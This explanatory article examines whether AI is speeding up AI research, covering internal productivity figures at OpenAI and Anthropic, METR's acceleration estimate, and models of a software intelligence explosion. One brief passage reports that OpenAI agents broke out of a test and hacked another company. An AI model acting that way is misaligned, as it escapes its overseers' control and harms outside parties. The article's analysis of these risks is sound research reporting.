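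AI that improves chip design can help build better AI, but only after a delay that better design can't remove. If a chip takes 18 months to design and another 18 to manufacture, test and install in large numbers, halving the design time brings it into use after 27 months instead of 36. Even with instant design, the remaining steps would take 18 months. Chan and colleagues give this delay as one of two reasons for focusing on software when they consider whether AI progress could suddenly accelerate. The other is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at the research that produces software advances.

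Progress in robotics takes even longer to speed up AI research. Epoch's six phases involve little physical work beyond jobs such as replacing broken parts in a data centre, so better robots would do little for the next training run. Robots could eventually build chip factories and data centres more quickly, and companies could sell robots to pay for compute. If the supply of chips became the main limit on AI progress, robotics might speed up that progress more than coding does, but over years rather than weeks.

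### Persuasion

Persuasion helps build better AI mainly by bringing in money. A more persuasive model might sell more subscriptions or help a company raise funds, and the company could spend the proceeds on chips. Inside the company, persuasiveness could just as easily slow research down. Researchers benefit from an agent that explains clearly why an experiment worked, but an agent that makes a bad experiment sound promising wastes their compute. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders found AI-assisted recommendations more convincing even though the recommendations were more often wrong.

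### Pure mathematics and the 9/4 exponent

AI systems proved many famous conjectures in 2026, but few of those theorems have an obvious use in training a model. Matrix multiplication is the most promising exception, because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total.

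In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, multiplies two n-by-n matrices with about n^2.81 multiplications instead of n^3, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which can be halved 12 times, that is (7/8)^12 ≈ 20% of the usual number. But each level requires more additions and data movement, and AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, so engineers rarely use Strassen's method to train models.

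The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices can match or come arbitrarily close to. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026 and, on November 24, released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

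That would be an enormous saving if nothing else changed. But an exponent describes only how the cost grows, and leaves out a constant factor. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 operations and the ordinary one takes about n³, the new method is cheaper only when

n^0.75 > C

The left side is 512 when n is 4,096 and rises to 4,096 when n is 65,536. The matrices in large language models mostly have between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of rows, so the new method could help only if C were at most in the hundreds or low thousands. If C were a million, the method would start to help at 100 million rows.

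The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice. A method with a small constant would still have to move data efficiently on real chips and control rounding errors, since models train with low-precision numbers. The 9/4 method is therefore unlikely to make training cheaper at today's sizes. The proof of the exponent is not good evidence that it would, but an implementation that beat the ordinary method on an AI chip would be.

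AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. But Gemini's 1% saving came from a faster kernel that did the usual multiplications and divided them into blocks that suited Google's chips better.

### Will AI research be automated before most other work?

Several of the skills that feed back are ones that AI is already good at. Chan and colleagues go further and argue that AI may well automate AI research before most other work. They give four reasons:

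1. AI research is mainly digital.
2. It has many clear measures of success.
3. Automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors.
4. AI companies have more data about their own work, and understand it better, than they do any other work.

AI research is digital, so automating it doesn't require robots, but the same is true of accounting and translation. Digital work can also involve long waits. An agent that writes the code for an experiment in a minute may still need weeks of computing to get the result.

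Only some AI research work has clear measures of success. Software can measure how fast code runs or how well a model predicts text, but not whether a research programme will matter in two years. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026, they knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two. Some workshop participants suspected that AI had automated certain tasks first because those tasks were unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, rapid progress on them would be weak evidence of progress on the rest.

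The prospect of an advantage gives companies a reason to try, but it doesn't make the work easier. Car companies also had good reasons to automate driving, yet METR found that self-driving software improved much more slowly than AI's software skills. Companies may also choose to hold back. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. It has said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

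The value of recorded workflows is harder to judge. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* that AI companies both build the models and produce examples of people doing AI research. Toner and colleagues add that researchers at these companies know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks. But a company's records contain much more code than reasoning. They may show that a researcher abandoned an idea but not why. There are also few examples of the very best judgement. Davidson suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations.

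The argument is therefore strong for engineering, where companies have the data and can check the results, but much weaker for deciding what to work on.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Better taste greatly speeds up AI research because every experiment uses compute. If one experiment in 20 leads to a useful improvement, and better taste raises that to one in ten, a company gets twice as many improvements from the same chips. Faster coding can't do this for a team that already has more experiments ready than it can run.

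It is hard to train a model to have taste, because feedback is slow and noisy. A unit test takes seconds and gives the same answer every time. Now suppose a new training method raises a model's score by 1 point, while the scores of otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers do n runs with the new method and n without it, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

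2 × √(2/n)

For the 1-point gain to be twice the standard error, n must be 32, so judging a single idea takes 64 training runs. Researchers save compute by using small models, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these extrapolations.

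A company could also train models on records of past experiments to predict the results of new ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The task was to predict which of two competing ideas from published papers had done better in experiments. Their system combined a search tool with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts, who did about as well as guessing. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

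This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train research taste directly. If a company could test only one idea from each pair, a system that was right 64% of the time would find 28% more of the better ideas than a coin toss would. But someone else had already thought of both ideas and described them clearly, and choosing between them is much easier than deciding which question a laboratory should study for the next year.

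Anthropic tested Claude models on smaller research decisions. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked it to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

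These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, and even a mediocre suggestion may beat a known mistake. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a Claude judge may favour the way Claude reasons.

Agents have also chosen their own experiments within a larger project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours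 of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents the quick feedback that most research lacks. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

Anthropic gives two replies to the objection that taste matters most. The first is that brilliant ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but people still have to decide what to make larger and which failures deserve attention. The second is that research would speed up even if Claude never developed good taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. That speedup depends on how quickly people can make good decisions. A researcher who used to choose one experiment a week and now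 has to choose 50 may choose less carefully, and each bad choice still uses compute.

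## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it

AI companies can easily count the hours their agents run, but measuring how much sooner the next model arrives because of those agents is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic published many internal figures in 2026. The table lists five kinds, ordered by how close they come to measuring research progress, with the closest last. For each kind, it also gives something that could raise the figure even if AI did not speed up research at all.

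| Measure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|
| Agent use | Agents take longer, or researchers switch to more expensive models |
| Code written | Programs get longer or less important |
| Tasks completed | Researchers give agents easier tasks |
| Experiments run | The company gets more chips |
| Model improvement | The company uses more training compute, or trains for the tests |

### Agent use

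In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the hours staff worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The September figure counts how long agents ran, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. Running time can overstate output, because an agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds far more to the total than one that fixes it in ten minutes. The figure could also be too low, since agents are often several times faster than people on tasks they can do, and eight hours of running time might replace several days of human work.

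OpenAI also values this use at the prices it charges customers. By that measure, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October, up 62% from September. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. These list prices are not OpenAI's costs, though, and OpenAI says the rise could reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more work. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, almost ten times the median, so a minority of the staff may account for much of the total.

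### Code written

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (approved and added to its main codebase) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Approval protects only partly against bad code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

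Good code can also be unimportant. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have had anyone spend four years on them, so they were worth less to it than that much of an engineer's time.

METR (2026) makes the same distinction between speed and value in a survey of technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but adds little value to the project. In an earlier survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. Counting all of that work as time saved would overstate how much AI speeds up the company's research.

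### Tasks completed

Finished tasks are a better measure of progress than lines of code, because a researcher wanted each one done. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task it gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. In September, OpenAI said success rates had generally risen since January, but that researchers had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Its November figures use an updated method and count only tasks that agents completed without help.

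| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic reports that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, while OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas work inside a company often depends on things that nobody has written down. OpenAI says it has nonetheless reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the table, because a system working under human direction can ask for help.

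Doubling the success rate can matter more than it seems, because delegating a task takes time too. Suppose a task would take a researcher 180 minutes, and it takes 50 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, delegation takes an average of

50 + 0.77 × 180 ≈ 189 minutes

which is longer than doing the task without AI. At 46%, it takes about 147 minutes, a saving of 33. In this example, agents become worth using once they succeed more than 28% of the time. Real failures are often less costly, because the researcher can rescue a partly finished job, and can do other work while the agent runs.

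The trend in the table may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate as well as better agents, because success varies greatly by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and for serving models to users.

Suppose those two success rates never changed, and researchers delegated only those two kinds of work. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks in March and 60% in October, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to about 57% because researchers had learned what agents are good at. That is useful, but it is different from agents getting better, and it ends once people have found all the suitable tasks.

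The success rate can also understate improvement. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which could keep the rate flat even if the agents improved a lot. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving its October agents the same tasks that researchers delegated in March.

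### Tests with fixed tasks

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so their scores aren't distorted by which tasks people choose to delegate. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but this is much easier than finding a result worth publishing.

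Anthropic also repeated its test of research decisions, in which a judge compares a model's proposed next step with the researcher's own. This time it used 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move rather than a wrong turn, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but could make the work worse if it took over every decision.

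Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work and METR's request for new evaluations also suggest that agents are weaker at open-ended work, although both tests were small.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index roughly measures the automated share, which is the fraction of AI research work that AI can do, weighted by human working time.

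A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July internal records, including messages and documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

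In August, Claude led 26% of the work in this sense, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly Claude's contribution grew, because the index counts only work that has crossed a threshold. For example, AI might do 45% of every task at a company in February and 55% in August. If AI leads a task whenever it does more than half of it, the share of tasks it leads jumps from zero to 100%, although the human share of the work falls only from 55% to 45%. Claude collaborated on, but did not lead, more than 64% of the work at Anthropic. If much of that work is just below the threshold, the index could soon rise steeply again without a matching fall in the work left for people.

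The index also does not measure time saved, because people still have to write the prompts and supervise the 26%. It weights work by how long it takes rather than how much it matters, so an hour spent choosing the company's next big training run counts the same as an hour spent tidying a dataset. Claude's ratings of its own role may be wrong, and staff may not record the parts of their work that Claude can't do, such as thinking about a problem on the way home.

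### What researchers say agents are worth

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers how much they would sacrifice to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff. According to The Rundown AI, the survey covered 101 people and concerned three months of access.

The speedup implied by these survey answers depends on how a team's output grows with its size. If output is proportional to headcount, and six people with agents do as much as ten without them, agents make each person 10/6 ≈ 1.67 times as productive. But adding people often helps less, because they have to coordinate and share chips. If output grows with the square root of headcount, six people without agents produce √0.6 ≈ 77% as much as ten, so agents only have to make the six 1.29 times as productive to match the ten.

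The median researcher would give up a smaller share of compute than of headcount, which is consistent with chips being scarcer than people. If output were proportional to compute, being willing to give up 30% of compute would imply a gain of about 1.43 times (1/0.7).

These figures are stated preferences. Nobody had to make the trade, and OpenAI did not measure what the smaller teams would have produced. Respondents might imagine losing their least productive colleagues first. They might also value agents for sparing them tedious work such as debugging, even if the agent took just as long. A team that has spent months reorganising its work around agents would suffer if it suddenly lost them, so it would value them more than if it had never had them.

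Anthropic asked its research teams a more direct question in March 2026. The median of 130 respondents estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. If each person at OpenAI benefited that much and output were proportional to headcount, the median researcher there should have been willing to lose 75% of the team, not 40%. The surveys covered different companies and models, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked.

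Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than four times. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used as evidence in its February risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Randomised trials of productivity

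METR knew about that difficulty from its own 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in familiar projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used models from early 2025. The error in their estimates still matters for surveys, because people may misjudge the benefits of better tools too. METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A company that judged success by the tests alone would therefore have recorded many successes that still needed work.

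In a progress report, METR (2026) summarises its follow-up data, which suggest that newer models do speed developers up. But the experiment became harder to run as the tools improved. Some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 80% on five of them and by 10% on the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%, while the saving across all ten is 45%.

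Running several agents at once causes another measurement problem. A developer might start three tasks that normally take three hours each and finish them all three hours later. A trial that timed each task separately would show no saving, even though the developer did nine hours of work in three. This matters at OpenAI, where more than two thirds of researchers have at least four agents running at the busiest point of an average day.

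Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how long software tasks take, and AI researchers also do many other things.

### From one task to a whole project

Imagine a research project that takes 30 working days: 12 for coding, 10 for waiting while experiments run, and 8 for planning and interpreting the results. An agent triples the speed of the coding. The project now takes

12/3 + 10 + 8 = 22 days

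which makes it 30/22 ≈ 1.36 times as fast, not three times. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need 18 days and would be only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Anthropic says it has already encountered this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. In the example, the 8 days of planning and interpretation would grow longer as coding became faster, so the whole project could speed up by even less than the calculation suggests.

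AI has also sped up some work other than coding. OpenAI's research teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the company's main internal channels for technical support have also declined.

The amount of code researchers produce can hint at bottlenecks. METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much faster its research was going. A reader discussing the estimate described a limiting case. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could only double the other work, and therefore their useful code.

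An eightfold increase therefore means something in this picture is wrong. Researchers may be producing code that needs little other work, such as quick tools and optional fixes, in which case the value of their code has risen much less than its volume. AI may also have made the other work faster, which would speed up research more. Kwa stressed that the assumptions and conclusion were his own and that others at METR disagreed.

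### Experiments run

The number of experiments is a better measure of progress than the amount of code, because an experiment can show directly whether an idea improves a model. OpenAI, which has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, reported that it was highest in August 2026. The number rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI's supply of compute also grew significantly over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

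A count of experiments also doesn't measure how much each one matters. On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%, even though the restrictions had taken away much of the researchers' access to the company's most advanced model. The researchers used the chips for other experiments, but OpenAI did not report whether they learned as much from them.

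### Faster model improvement

Faster improvement in the models themselves is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR (2026) points out that this evidence arrives late, because better research shows up only after someone has trained a model that benefits from it. Analysts also have to subtract the effects of human research and extra training compute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted to measure this speedup from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

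METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

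*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

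Anthropic's figures are smaller the more directly they measure progress. The company produces eight times as much code, its staff estimate that their output is four times as high, and its models improve 1.9 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from the baselines. The staff compared their output with having no AI, while METR compared recent progress with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from Claude. The full effect of AI could therefore be larger than METR's figure suggests.

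Most of the speedup seems to come from AI assisting people. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Interviews at OpenAI suggest that this may be changing. Staff said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement.

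Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Its public statements were also more definite than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that a speedup of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

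This small difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge its risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution remains a judgement because there is no otherwise identical company to compare with Anthropic where researchers work without Claude. A company could get a better estimate by randomly assigning some teams to work without agents for three months and comparing their results with those of the other teams. The teams would need comparable projects, and the people judging the results would need to be unaware of which teams had used AI. Researchers who would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than lose their agents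 are unlikely to volunteer for such an experiment.

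## When gains in AI research compound

METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before does not show whether the pace will keep rising. Suppose AI tools let a company double the efficiency of its AI in six months instead of twelve. (Efficiency is the useful output AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do.) If every later doubling also takes six months, the tools have sped up progress once, and the pace has stayed the same since. After three years, the company's AI is 64 times as efficient instead of eight times. If the doublings take six months, then five, then a little over four, each gain helps the next one arrive sooner and the acceleration sustains itself. If they take six, seven and then eight months, the benefit is fading.

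AI helps improve AI in all three cases, so a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed. Faster progress from hiring more people doesn't count. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution to research is not yet large enough for such an explosion, but is probably getting close.

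### Jones's equation

The usual way to tell these cases apart comes from economics. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe how researchers have since applied it to single technologies:

dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

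The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But people who work at the same time often try the same idea or wait for one another's results, so economists usually assume λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

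(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ / A^β

With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate of A if the team's size stays the same. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each one works only once. For example, early developers of language models gained a lot by removing duplicated text from their training data, but later developers can't make that gain again.

A fixed team's percentage progress therefore keeps slowing whenever β is above zero. Jones explained steady growth by pointing out that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had also been growing.

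### When AI does all the research

Now assume that AI does all of the research and that the company has a fixed amount of compute, C. If its AI becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research input is then C × A, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger, which means λ > β, or

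r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. With λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that A^β grows roughly in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. If r is above 1, doubling total research more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of research takes less time.

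The condition assumes that AI can do every task and that experiments don't run short of compute. If either assumption fails, r > 1 may not be enough.

With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software currently takes to double the efficiency of training. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

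| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 7.9 months | 16.1 months | 93 months |
| 1.00 | the same | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.26 | 13% shorter | 2.5 months | 1.2 months | 26 months |
| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 1.2 months | about a week | 16 months |

Even with r at 0.83, AI keeps improving, but a thousandfold gain takes almost eight years instead of 16 months.

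Holding compute fixed also slows progress at first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would at first progress half as fast, and would have to double its rate of software progress to regain its former speed.

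### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research input. If a technology improves at a steady exponential rate, I^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, because otherwise the growth rate would change. This means λ × g_I = β × g_A, where g_I and g_A are the growth rates of input and technology, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

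If efficiency doubles twice a year while research input doubles once, r is 2.

Some of the best data comes from chess programs. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have updated frequently. For each version from 2013 to 2024, they measured how much less computing it needed to play as well as an earlier one. Progress was fairly smooth apart from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

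AI research has no comparable record, so *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) combines average rates of software progress with the number of papers published in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these and other results and adds its own estimate.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
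|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all of the ranges include values below it. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and that result depends on counting papers.

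Ho and Whitfill also measured research input at OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending. On a logarithmic scale, the combined input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1. This put r at about 0.96, slightly below 1, whereas another measure of input gave 1.89 for the same technology.

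### Why r is hard to measure

Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding whose research to count. Language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves that work out, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research. Suppose efficiency triples every year. For the same technology, r is about 1.6 if the number of relevant researchers doubles every year, but about 2.7 if a wider count that includes slower-growing fields rises by only 50% a year.

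Efficiency is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Their estimates also concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli gives most weight to efficiency in running models. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so his r is close to 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Across the range he considers plausible, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, r would vary from about 0.5 to 2.3 even if the staff figure were exactly right.

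Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period behind these estimates. Some software improvements help much more when a company has a lot of compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Estimates that credit all of that gain to research overstate r for a company with fixed compute. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for agents, which leads them to understate r.

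With so little data, separate values of λ and β are even less reliable than their ratio. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But λ = 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. With λ = 1 and the same r of about 1.39, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

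Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, meaning that research has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, so the data must be too poor to show it.

### Stretching the equation too far

Even with better data, it would be unclear whether Jones's equation holds under such extreme conditions. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation could increase research input by several orders of magnitude almost at once.

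Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a researcher a day. If AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress 10,000 times as fast, so a doubling of efficiency that used to take 4.5 months would take 20 minutes.

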